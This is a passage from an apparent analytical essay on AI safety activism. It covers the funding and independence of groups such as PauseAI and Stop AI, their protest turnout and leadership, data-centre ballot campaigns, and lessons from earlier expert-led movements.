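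Transformer predicted in March 2026 that PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to get much of the Anthropic money, and that groups whose work makes the company look responsible would do better. A participant in *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, an online discussion among effective altruists, expected the donors to be "pro-Anthropic" and worried that their shared opinions would distort the community's judgment. Both forecasts could be wrong. But donors can influence what a charity says even without attaching conditions, because a charity that hopes for a second gift may avoid saying things they would dislike.

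Some organizations protect themselves by refusing such money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also turns down personal gifts from employees of companies that build the most advanced AI. But Epoch AI takes money from AI companies. When Transformer looked, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

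A protest group would have more to lose than most groups by accepting donations from current and former Anthropic employees. Opponents could call it a front for Anthropic's shareholders, and its own members might believe them. A successful pause would also presumably cut the value of the shares its donors planned to give, so the group would have a financial interest that conflicts with its goal. But an Anthropic employee who pays for a campaign to halt Anthropic's research is acting against their own financial interest, which is some evidence of sincerity. The group could limit these donations to former employees who have sold their shares, and it could publish every large donation.

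How employees give may also affect which groups they can easily fund. Anthropic works with firms that run donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set aside money for charity before choosing the recipients. These funds normally pay registered charities. One reader of da Rui and Fournes had most of their donation money in such a fund, which made PauseAI US, a registered American charity, easier to support than PauseAI. Groups set up mainly to lobby usually have a different tax status, so they may struggle to get this money even from donors who like them.

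Grassroots groups could also benefit without taking any Anthropic money. In an invented example, other donors give $95 million a year to research and $5 million to grassroots work. If Anthropic's staff covered $19 million of the research funding, the other donors could move that amount to grassroots groups, which would then have $24 million. The same reader, a donor, wanted to support groups that wouldn't soon be "inundated with Anthropic money", and thought Elmore's hostility to the company might make PauseAI US an especially good choice.

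### Insiders who have taken a public stand

AI company employees don't always side with their employers. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI workers' political donations were closer to Anthropic's position on AI than to their own boss's. Anthropic employees had given $401,250 by March 2026 to campaigns supporting four candidates who favour AI safety laws. Dario Amodei, the company's CEO, gave $1 million to a political fund that promotes AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. The Anthropic donations are weaker evidence of political independence because the donors were agreeing with their company.

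All of this money went towards regulation, which employees can support much more easily than a halt to their own work. Some people in the field have given up more for the same cause. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 in 2025, more than they earned that year, mostly to candidates who support AI safety laws.

Coxon went further by resigning from Anthropic. Many people had already warned of extinction, but Coxon's warning attracted so much attention partly because it came from someone who had worked at a leading company. The resignation also made the warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

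A resignation like this gives a campaign a witness, but someone still has to invite the people who heard the warning to a meeting and find them something to do. Da Rui and Fournes see these as separate jobs, with researchers who leave over safety sending an important signal to other influential people and PauseAI organizing the public. Former insiders can send that signal without running the campaign or choosing its demands, and keeping them out of those roles would leave fewer reasons to suspect that a company was steering it.

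Researchers who never speak in public can help too. One reader of PauseAI's appeal apologized for doing technical safety research instead of joining in. A volunteer from PauseAI's Australian chapter replied that its meetings with politicians "could not work if we couldn't point to technical research."

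## What the community's own protest groups have achieved

PauseAI has the fullest record of any AI safety group that has tried to organize the public. Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 by opening a server on Discord, a chat platform. Only a handful of people came to its first protest that May, and most of its early volunteers were new to advocacy. By June 2026, according to da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people applied to volunteer every month. Its three-year budget was less than $600,000, or roughly $13,000 a year for each national group.

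Fournes, who is PauseAI's chief executive, and da Rui gave these figures while asking for donations. Outsiders can check the figures for marches and open letters, because reporters saw the marches and the letters list their signatories, but only PauseAI can count its applicants, paying members and emails.

In February 2026 PauseAI brought about 80 people from fifteen countries to Brussels for training. Within weeks, some of them had founded a Belgian chapter and others had started a project where volunteer lawyers look into suing governments for neglecting AI risk. The French chapter has more than 100 paying members and paid staff, and it opened ten local groups in about six months. For a campaign about jobs, it held demonstrations in three cities at once and estimates that supporters sent over 1,000 emails to decision-makers.

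But much of what PauseAI counts as success is work aimed at elites. Its German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament and got 152 professors to sign a call for "red lines" on AI. The British chapter persuaded 60 policymakers to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *TIME*'s story about the letter revealed that the company hadn't let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, though it might have done so anyway. These are good results for volunteers, but a small policy group could have achieved most of them without organizing anyone.

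PauseAI also held a conference at the European Parliament, which eight members attended. One member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. So far PauseAI has tried to show such support mainly by mobilizing. Its first campaign across chapters, timed for an AI summit in India, produced thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. It has also built a tool that lets people send a personalized email in under a minute. A politician who knows this will probably take such an email less seriously than the one that took an Australian volunteer six hours. But the tool's first campaign gave PauseAI its first real figures on how many people took part in a campaign.

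### The two London marches

PauseAI and Pull the Plug organized a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in February 2026, which drew about 300 people by PauseAI's count. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British chapter, said that a pause is "the only sensible option" if companies don't know how to make their technology safe (PauseAI, 2026). Da Rui and Fournes write that at a meeting after the march, people who had come because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord."

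A participant disputed this in a comment, saying that people had sat at tables of about eight and discussed their concerns, and that one person from each table had read out a list. As far as the participant could tell, nobody had changed their mind, and the organizers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. The dispute doesn't affect the headcount, but it is a reason to be careful with PauseAI's descriptions of what its supporters think.

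PauseAI outlasted its October funding deadline, and its march on 21 November drew about 1,000 people, more than three times as many as February's. Some of this growth must be due to the surge of attention in September. But newly worried people could only join a march if somebody had organized one, which is why da Rui and Fournes had argued that a movement must exist before its moment comes. Gates appealed for grassroots funding four days after the march, so PauseAI may still not have been financially secure.

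PauseAI also has trouble attracting public endorsements. Someone at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, suggested in a comment that PauseAI's main problem was its poor reputation. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had won much more support than a similar one from PauseAI, although the centre's own survey found that people wanted AI development to slow down or pause. Fournes replied that PauseAI reached fewer people, noting that the institute spent $17 million in 2024, about 85 times what PauseAI spends in an average year. He added that some prominent scientists keep their distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. If he is right about the scientists, more money would solve only part of the problem.

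### Whether members become leaders

Alarming news can triple the size of a march without anyone learning to run a local group, so developing organizers is a harder test than turnout. PauseAI does fairly well on it, because both the international organization and its French chapter have survived losing the leader who did most to build them. Meindertsma handed over the leadership of the international organization in December 2025 and now sits on the board. Fournes had worked for PauseAI full time and unpaid for two years, mostly building up the French chapter, which kept opening local groups after he left to run the international organization.

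Some newer volunteers have also become leaders. The leader of the Spanish chapter joined PauseAI in 2025 and wrote about the Brussels conference a few months after attending it. Da Rui and Fournes say that the volunteers who trained at the 2025 conference went on to train a second and third generation, some of whom now run national chapters.

They are also open about their failures. Some local groups ended because one or two people moved away or got busy. PauseAI's first team retreat produced no clear outcome. For a long time, about twenty people shared PauseAI's leadership, and different ones came to each meeting. PauseAI then replaced them with a small paid team.

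There is no figure for how many of PauseAI's volunteers stay active. At 200 applications a month, PauseAI hears from about 2,400 would-be volunteers a year. If 10% of them were still active after a year, fifteen national groups would gain an average of 16 people each. If only 1% were, most groups would gain one or two. Da Rui and Fournes say that newcomers are arriving faster than PauseAI can take them in, so some applicants may never get a first task. In 2026 PauseAI was setting up a contact database, which should let it count how many of the people who join in one year are running events the next.

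Some founders leave early. Gates had stopped working full time in grassroots advocacy less than a year after starting Humans in Control. The group was a partner in October's national walkout, but it is too new for anyone to know how well it will do under other leaders.

### PauseAI US and Stop AI

PauseAI's chapters are in countries that don't build the most advanced AI. One potential donor gave this as the main reason for not supporting PauseAI. The donor guessed that a treaty is about three times as likely to succeed if it starts with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. A volunteer replied that countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China might find it easier to propose a compromise.

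If the donor is right, much depends on PauseAI US, which had only three employees in mid-2026. One of them said its top priority was getting volunteers across the country to meet congressional staff in their home districts. This is promising because a volunteer has to prepare for a meeting and can bring someone new to the next one. De Simone told Transformer that PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposals. But Elmore still leads it, so nobody knows whether it could survive without her, and some donors won't support it while she stays.

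Stop AI is harder to judge by the same standard, since a few people can carry out civil disobedience without recruiting many others. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer about Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, but Social Change Lab, based on its research, credits them with bringing the subject to wide attention, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. To help its cause in the same way, Stop AI would need moderate allies ready to use the attention, and it could seriously harm those allies if one of its members turned violent.

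### Stop the AI Race

Michaël Trazzi attended a PauseAI protest that he found too small and brief to put pressure on a company, and his disappointment may have helped make him an organizer. In 2025 he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He later became a Frame fellow and organized a protest called Stop the AI Race in San Francisco in March 2026.

Transformer estimated that mostly male and nearly all-white crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Anybody could understand the sign that read "IT'S SMART ENOUGH", but another, "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", makes sense only to people who know that AI runs on chips called GPUs.

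The next march went better. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), a picture report for the news site Mission Local, describes hundreds of people walking from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined them, says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that a march against AI in general would have had no appeal, but that this one's demand for a conditional pause was unusually elegant. So the condition that makes the demand hard to explain to a passer-by can also attract people, though Sloan, who keeps a "lab blog", is probably easier to attract this way than most.

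In September, about two dozen people came to a Stop the AI Race rally outside Dreamforce, a business software conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). That is about an eighth of the turnout at July's march, even if the march drew only 200 people. The comparison is a little unfair, because the march was on a Saturday and the rally was on a Thursday morning, when most people work.

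| Date | Protest | Turnout | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI's first protest | a handful | da Rui and Fournes |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, London | about 300 | da Rui and Fournes |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | a few dozen to a couple of hundred | Transformer |
| July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | hundreds | Hunter |
| September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | about two dozen | Torrez |
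| November 2026 | PauseAI, London | around 1,000 | Mills |

The groups can clearly draw bigger crowds than they could in 2023. But a crowd of 300 could be 300 regular supporters, which an organizer would much prefer, or 30 regulars and 270 people who never return. Stop the AI Race could find out how many return by asking people for contact details at one march and checking who comes to the next.

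### A march that needs 100,000 pledges

MIRI has tried to avoid small crowds. On *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, visitors pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence, but only if 100,000 people make the same pledge. MIRI explains there that small marches "can send the wrong message". By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about as many as work on AI safety full time. MIRI was still asking for pledges in August.

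The total would have to grow about 95-fold. Other movements have reached such numbers. Brookings (2025) reports that a coalition of progressive groups drew at least 100,000 people to Washington for the People's March in January 2025, far fewer than the first Women's March drew in 2017. But those groups presumably had many members and supporters to invite.

MIRI's low count is hard to interpret. A conditional pledge takes almost no effort, so the count may mean that there are few sympathizers, but it may also leave out sympathizers who think the target is out of reach and see no reason to pledge. The page also starts from the belief that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. Some people who would support a treaty don't believe that, and may not want to join a march based on it.

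The bigger weakness is that a pledge leaves people waiting. Someone who signs up in Ohio gets updates from MIRI but doesn't have to meet anybody. If MIRI introduced the first thousand signers to others in their own cities, they could start local groups now and look for the other 99,000 together.

### Why data-centre campaigns won

Opponents of data centres have had far more success at the ballot box. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Two weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump Jr says investors underestimated the AI backlash* that the president's son had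 made this claim to Axios.

These campaigners asked voters to support limits that were already very popular, so their results are weak evidence that they are much better organizers than the people at PauseAI. Suppose support for limits averages 71% across towns, as Gallup's national poll suggests, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Then about 98% of towns would have a majority for limits, and campaigners would expect to win 40 of 41 votes without persuading anyone. Towns that hold such a vote probably dislike data centres more than average, which would make winning easier still.

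The sweep is therefore weak evidence of skill at persuasion. Getting the question onto 41 ballots is better evidence of organizing, because campaigners usually have to collect signatures or convince a local council to call a vote. It is less clear who did this work, though residents and local campaigners led earlier fights, such as those in Arizona and North Carolina. A temporary local ban may need the votes of only three or four councillors, and residents can meet them at a public hearing. People who know their neighbours and the council's timetable are good at this, even if they know nothing about AI.

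The choice of venue probably explains much of the gap. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. A candidate for Congress could safely ignore so few people. In a ballot measure, however, voters decide on data centres directly, including those who care much more about rent. The size of the electorate matters too. The 1,000 people who marched with PauseAI in November were a tiny share of a city of about nine million, but they would be a third of the voters in a town with a turnout of 3,000.

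The data centre campaigners were also asking for much less than PauseAI. A town can refuse a data centre on its own, and the company can look for another town. PauseAI wants a treaty that would stop every AI company in the world, which no town can grant. PauseAI might have won some victories by now if its volunteers had worked on data centres, but Narayanan estimates that even a year-long statewide ban would slow AI down by only hours.

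Money explains less, or is at least harder to compare. PauseAI has been poor, but local campaigns can be cheap, and the AI safety side has had money for other kinds of politics. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes political funds that favour AI safety as a major force in the midterm elections. Anthropic's $20 million gift to one such group would have paid for PauseAI's first three years more than thirty times over. Donors evidently preferred influencing elections to paying for organizers.

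The two kinds of organizers may differ in skill, but the ballot results can't show by how much, because the popular question, friendly venue and modest demand also affected the outcome. A better comparison would give both the same task. The national walkout of 20 October came close, since Food & Water Watch and National Nurses United backed the same demand as Stop the AI Race. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, where protesters called for a freeze on rapid AI development. If the partners recorded which organization each person signed up through, they could compare how many of each group's recruits were still active by spring.

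PauseAI's French chapter has already tried a more local approach, asking candidates in municipal elections to make pledges on AI safety. The national press covered the campaign. A town council can't negotiate a treaty, but this kind of campaign gives volunteers work between marches, since they can meet candidates in person and later hold the winners to their pledges.

### How the groups handle violence

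A group that lets anyone join will sometimes attract dangerous people. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had purportedly made. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over a couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

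The person arrested had posted only 34 messages in two years on a server open to anyone, so the arrest is weak evidence of how PauseAI chooses its leaders. If a senior member of Stop AI did make the threat, that would be a worse sign, because a group can get to know its senior members better and has more say over who they are.

Crowds at ordinary marches also include people who accept violence in principle. Brookings found that 33% of participants at the People's March agreed that Americans "may have to resort to violence" to save the country. Very few of them will ever hurt anybody, so groups can't rely on screening. In a movement of 100,000 members with one planning an attack, a check that correctly cleared 99% of the harmless members would still flag about 1,000 of them. A group can do more by setting clear rules, enforcing them quickly, and teaching moderators how to handle worrying messages.

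PauseAI forbids illegal acts, requires every member to sign a code of conduct, and promises to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence. Chapters use its name under a licence that the international team can revoke. In June 2026, however, the team hadn't finished taking control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, so a rogue chapter might have been able to keep posting after losing its licence. PauseAI also shares its name with PauseAI US, which it doesn't run. One reader warned that the public will judge each group by what the other does, however often they explain that they are separate.

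Transformer suggests that organizing can prevent violence by giving angry people a more structured outlet. This is plausible only if someone notices when a newcomer is becoming desperate and finds them something useful to do. PauseAI gets 200 applications a month and has too few people to answer them, so it will miss some of these newcomers.

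## How earlier movements combined experts and organizers

PauseAI has had to train its own organizers, most of them beginners. Experts who warned of other dangers could often turn to organizers already working in unions, churches and older protest groups.

### The atomic scientists

Like AI safety researchers, many of the atomic scientists of 1945 had helped build the thing they warned about. Two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress received the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had written. It would have let military officers run American atomic research, and it threatened prison for scientists who shared secrets. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Representative Andrew May allowed a single day of hearings, so the physicist Leo Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby Congress, and asked the public to help. They won a second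 day of hearings and testified at it. President Truman then withdrew his support, and by December the bill was effectively dead.

*The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes these campaigners as mainly young, junior scientists from the wartime laboratories. It is an undergraduate thesis that relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's 1965 history of the movement. J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who already advised the government, signed a telegram supporting the bill. So the scientists with the best access to officials at first defended the officials' plan, while their juniors organized against it.

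The junior scientists founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, with a small Washington office and one secretary. At its peak it had about 3,000 members, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. That is nearly three times the number of people who worked full time on AI safety in 2025, but too few to threaten many senators' reelection.

To reach a larger audience, the scientists worked with organizations that already had one. In November 1945 the Federation and eleven civilian groups set up the National Committee on Atomic Information. *National Committee on Atomic Information Records* (Kerwin, 2012) lists the American Federation of Labor, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the Federal Council of Churches, the League of Women Voters and the National Council of Jewish Women among the organizations that worked with it. The committee sent them speakers and newsletters.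 By June 1946 it had sold 30,000 copies of a leaflet that included tips on running a community forum. Young Congregationalists re-enacted the Senate's atomic energy hearings at a summer conference with 300 delegates. The church already knew how to run such a conference, so the scientists only had to interest it in the subject.

In Hahrie Han's terms, most of this was mobilizing. Civic groups taught their members about the bomb and asked them to write to Congress, where Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. Drueding reports that letters supporting McMahon's bill fell to a trickle almost overnight after Canada arrested people in February 1946 on suspicion of passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. A senator then proposed giving a military board a say in the new commission's work. Thorfin Hogness, a chemist from Chicago, met General Eisenhower, the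 army's chief of staff, and, with his support, negotiated a narrower role for the board. Truman signed the bill that August. It established civilian control, although Congress had added the death penalty for some leaks.

The campaign therefore needed both public support and private access. It also had a fairly easy target, because Congress could grant civilian control by passing a law. The scientists cared more about international control of atomic energy, which they failed to achieve. They lobbied the American public to support a plan at the United Nations, but American voters had no power over Stalin, and the talks ended in deadlock in 1948. PauseAI also wants an international agreement, so this failure may be a better guide for it than the victory in Congress.

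The alliance with civic groups was short. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee on Atomic Information fired its director, Daniel Melcher. Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it did so because some of its leaders feared communist influence. The committee dissolved in 1948. The unions and churches had given the scientists an audience, but they had other priorities, and the scientists had few local members of their own who could continue the work without these groups.

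### The nuclear freeze

Some of the pacifist groups that publicized nuclear dangers in the 1940s, including the Fellowship of Reconciliation, were still active 35 years later. Their survival helped Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm and studied military policy at MIT. In 1979 she urged a meeting of peace groups to unite behind one demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The next year she wrote up the demand as a short "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which the Fellowship, the Quakers' American Friends Service Committee and an antiwar network of clergy helped issue.

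Forsberg wrote the proposal, and others built the campaign. In western Massachusetts, Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, worked with local volunteers to put a nuclear freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It passed in 59 of 62 towns. Kehler later coordinated the national campaign. In June 1982, up to a million people rallied in New York. Of the states that voted on a freeze that year, only Arizona rejected it.

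This is close to the arrangement PauseAI wants, with specialists working out the details and volunteers campaigning for a demand short enough to fit on a badge. Forsberg's demand, like PauseAI's, was for a halt that both rivals would have to observe. But the campaign also shows how politicians can satisfy a popular movement with a symbolic vote. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 and voted to fund the new MX nuclear missile later that month. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze, but in 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians still disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve for it.

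### Researchers who marched for themselves

In January 2017, a few people in science and public health, inspired by the Women's March, began to plan a March for Science with almost no experience of organizing protests. Three months later, on Earth Day, people marched in about 600 places around the world, and the organizers put the total at more than a million. The environmental group Earth Day Network helped run the Washington event, but researchers and their supporters mostly mobilized themselves. Technical people can evidently turn out in large numbers if they are angry enough, whatever Holly Elmore has found about those who understand AI safety.

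The scientists who organized the March for Science mostly filled it with people like themselves. The sociologist Dana Fisher surveyed the crowds at several large Washington marches of the period, including this one, for *American Resistance* (2019), and found them highly educated and overwhelmingly left-leaning. The political scientist Matthew Motta surveyed the public shortly before and after the march. In *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists* (2018), he reported that liberals had become warmer towards scientists and conservatives cooler. His study covers only a few days, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted, but it should worry an AI campaign that needs votes from both parties.

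The marches of 2018 were much smaller than those of 2017. In 2025, a new group, Stand Up for Science, organized rallies for American researchers who wanted to protest against cuts to science. If the marchers of 2017 had joined local groups with regular meetings and work to do, the researchers of 2025 might not have needed a new group.

### Organizers who learned the science

ACT UP began as a group of activists, some of whom then studied the science. The writer Larry Kramer gave the speech that led to its founding in New York in March 1987, when AIDS was killing thousands of gay men and the government was slow to approve drugs. Its members included people with AIDS and their friends, and some had learned to organize in the civil rights and women's health movements. Hardly any knew how a drug trial worked. Iris Long, a chemist who had worked in the drug industry, offered to teach them, and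 a group of members began to study trial design, drug regulation and virology.

In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters. ACT UP had already briefed reporters on which rules it wanted changed. The next year Anthony Fauci, the government's leading AIDS scientist, backed one of its main demands, a "parallel track" that would let patients take promising drugs outside a trial. The sociologist Steven Epstein explains in *Impure Science* (1996) how activists earned credibility by learning the researchers' technical language. Some later joined the committees that planned trials.

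ACT UP took about two years to get from its first meeting to changes in how officials handled experimental drugs. This fits the view, common in discussions of AI safety careers, that a capable outsider can pick up the technical side fairly quickly. But ACT UP's members had an unusual reason to study, since many expected to die. Researchers also needed their cooperation, because a trial can't run without patients willing to follow its rules. An outsider who learns how companies train language models doesn't gain similar leverage over OpenAI.

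Expertise also divided ACT UP. Members who worked closely with government scientists grew apart from those who distrusted the scientists or cared more about housing and poverty, and in 1992 some of the treatment specialists left to form the Treatment Action Group. An AI movement that trains its own experts could split in a similar way.

### Activists with effective altruist donors

Farm-animal campaigns are the most relevant case for funding because they share some donors with AI safety. The Humane League started in Philadelphia in 2005 as a small grassroots group, and its staff learned to campaign by protesting against restaurants and food companies. Effective altruists began recommending it to donors in the 2010s. In 2016 Open Philanthropy began giving it and similar groups large grants to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

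The donors compared groups, paid for more staff and let experienced campaigners choose which company to embarrass next, without having to become activists themselves. Hundreds of companies promised to change, and the share of American hens kept cage-free rose from less than 10% in 2015 to about 40% a decade later. State laws account for some of the rise. McDonald's had made its promise in September 2015, before Open Philanthropy's first large grants, so the funder was expanding a campaign that already worked.

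An AI donor could copy the method but might find it harder to judge the results. Companies make their egg pledges publicly, and the hens affected can be counted, whereas a grant to PauseAI might produce nothing countable for years. The egg campaigns also didn't need a mass movement, because a few dozen determined people can put heavy pressure on a restaurant chain. Harris (2021), in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, a summary of case studies for the farmed animal movement, even recommends exploring ways to bypass public opinion. The record suggests that effective altruists can work well with professional activists, but it offers little evidence about whether they can help to organize millions of people.

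### The lessons others have drawn for AI

Social Change Lab has tried to apply this kind of history to AI. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) found the movement small, concentrated in rich countries and divided between those worried about present harms and those worried about extinction. They called most advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", as quoted in Transformer. They want the groups to coordinate better, and funders to support decentralized public campaigning. They also calculate that civic efforts to make AI safe receive less than 0.1% of the world's AI funding, though industry investment is so large that almost any charitable cause would look tiny beside it.

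Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an essay by a member of Social Change Lab, lists five ingredients of a mass movement: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. Its most useful point is that trigger events, such as the Chernobyl disaster or the murder of George Floyd, mostly amplify movements that already exist. PauseAI's larger London march after Jacob Coxon's resignation seems to fit this pattern.

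The list is less useful for predicting which movements will succeed. Anyone who looks back at a successful movement will find a grievance, a leader and an opportunity, but many failed movements had them too. Leaders are especially hard to identify in advance. The essay describes Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who warned of human extinction, as a potential leader who didn't catch on, and few people in 2018 would have expected Greta Thunberg, then a Swedish schoolgirl, to lead a climate movement.

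Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that climate campaigners benefited from using many tactics at once. Some tried to change public opinion, while others elected green candidates or bought shares in energy companies to challenge them. She also thinks some technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects, and are sometimes "very rude and dismissive".

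Social Change Lab has some stake in these conclusions. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it reports raising about $240,000 in a year for its work on AI, climate and animal movements. It lists the Climate Emergency Fund, which supports disruptive climate protest, among its donors. An organization that studies movements for their funders is unlikely to conclude that movements aren't worth funding. Its experiments deserve more weight than its general advice because other researchers can repeat them.

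Joseph Miller of PauseAI's British chapter prefers the older example of the British abolitionists. He told Transformer that they changed the public's mind "very successful[ly], very quickly" although slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to end. Campaigners formed the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and took about three more decades to end slavery itself.

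Miller is right that public opinion moved faster than the law. By 1792, five years after the committee first met, about 390,000 people had signed petitions against the slave trade. The House of Commons voted that year to end it gradually, but the House of Lords stalled, and war with France then made reform look dangerous. On the same timeline, AI campaigners would have a huge following in 2031 but no major law until 2046, well after many of them expect superintelligence.

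The abolitionists also built on an existing organization. Nine of the committee's twelve founders were Quakers, who had meeting houses, printers and correspondents all over the country. Thomas Clarkson, who wasn't a Quaker, rode thousands of miles to gather evidence and help set up local committees, and William Wilberforce argued the case in Parliament. Formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano told audiences what they had lived through. The AI safety community has people who could do Clarkson's research and perhaps Wilberforce's lobbying, but it has no equivalent of the Quaker network. The historian Christopher Brown, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed about abolition, doesn't think it was inevitable, which is a reason not to assume that a just cause will win in the end.

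### Whether PauseAI is copying the climate movement

Climate change is the comparison AI campaigners use most. According to Transformer, the writer Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that the right response to global warming in 1970 would have been activism rather than a foolproof plan, and recommended "panic, lobbying, and outrage" for AI. Some critics in effective altruism reply that PauseAI copies the forms of climate protest without what made them work. They point out that climate protesters had a scientific consensus behind them, and compare a protest about extinction from AI to an Extinction Rebellion march in the mid-nineteenth century.

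The critics are right that climate scientists' warnings came before the large protests. The climate scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate in 1988, and the UN's climate panel first found a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995. Greta Thunberg's school strikes and Extinction Rebellion's blockades in London came more than twenty years later.

But the nineteenth century is much too early a comparison for AI. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. A large share of the field thinks the danger is serious, though there is no consensus that disaster is coming. This is more like climate science around the time of Hansen's testimony.

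Other movements organized people even though experts disagreed. Arms-control specialists argued bitterly about the freeze, and ACT UP opposed the way most researchers ran trials. But nobody doubted that nuclear weapons or HIV could kill, whereas AI campaigners have to persuade people of the danger as well as the remedy. If a nurse asks whether the experts agree, an honest organizer has to say that they don't, but that many of them think there is a real chance of catastrophe. That may be enough for the nurse, since most Americans already say they are concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. An official who has to defend a treaty against industry lawyers will probably want more agreement among experts.

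Climate campaigners could also build on an existing movement, an advantage the critics overlook. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* notes that the modern environmental movement spent its first few decades mainly on local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles and proposed dams in the Grand Canyon. Much of its attention turned to the climate only in the late 1980s. By then it had members, lawyers and local branches, so the scientists didn't have to recruit a movement from nothing. PauseAI has no existing movement to build on, unless the residents who fight data centres become one.

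AI Impacts also finds that local issues make it easier to form partnerships across party lines. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change has become politically polarized in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". PauseAI forbids illegal acts, which rules out some of the best-known climate tactics, such as blockading roads or offices. The criticism that PauseAI imitates climate activism is weaker than the criticism of its timing.

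### How far a few cases can be trusted

The atomic scientists won a political fight in Congress, and ACT UP's organizers mastered a technical subject. These cases show that both are possible, but a donor can't tell from them how often such efforts succeed.

Many well-known expert campaigns had outside organizers, but this does not show that expert campaigns need them, because the campaigns that failed may have had organizers just as often. Suppose that experts started 100 campaigns, that 80 of them had experienced organizers, and that one campaign in ten succeeded whether or not it had organizers. Historians would then write about ten successes, eight of which had organizers, even though the organizers made no difference.

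The cases differ in too many other ways to show how much organizing experience affected their outcomes. The March for Science had inexperienced founders, but it also had vague aims, which may make a campaign fade whoever runs it. The freeze had excellent organizers but faced a hostile president. It is also difficult to decide which campaigns succeeded. The atomic scientists, for example, got the law they wanted but not the treaty, which mattered more to them.

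Animal Charity Evaluators admitted that some of its case studies of other movements had neglected how animal advocates affected those movements. It had been so eager to learn from them that it hadn't asked how to be a good ally to them. AI safety groups could easily repeat this mistake with unions or churches, which will want to know what they get in return for their members' help.

A researcher could get better evidence by listing every advocacy group that American scientists founded between, say, 1945 and 2000, including forgotten ones, recording which had an experienced organizer in their first year, and comparing the groups' membership ten years later. Organizers may prefer causes that already look promising, so it would help to compare groups that started with similar funding and public support.

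## Recruiting organizers from other movements

Nobody has made that comparison, so an AI safety group that wants more organizing skill has little evidence about how best to get it. It could hire organizers, have them mentor its own members, form a coalition with membership organizations such as unions, or fund independent groups to do the organizing. The costs below are rough guesses for the United States.

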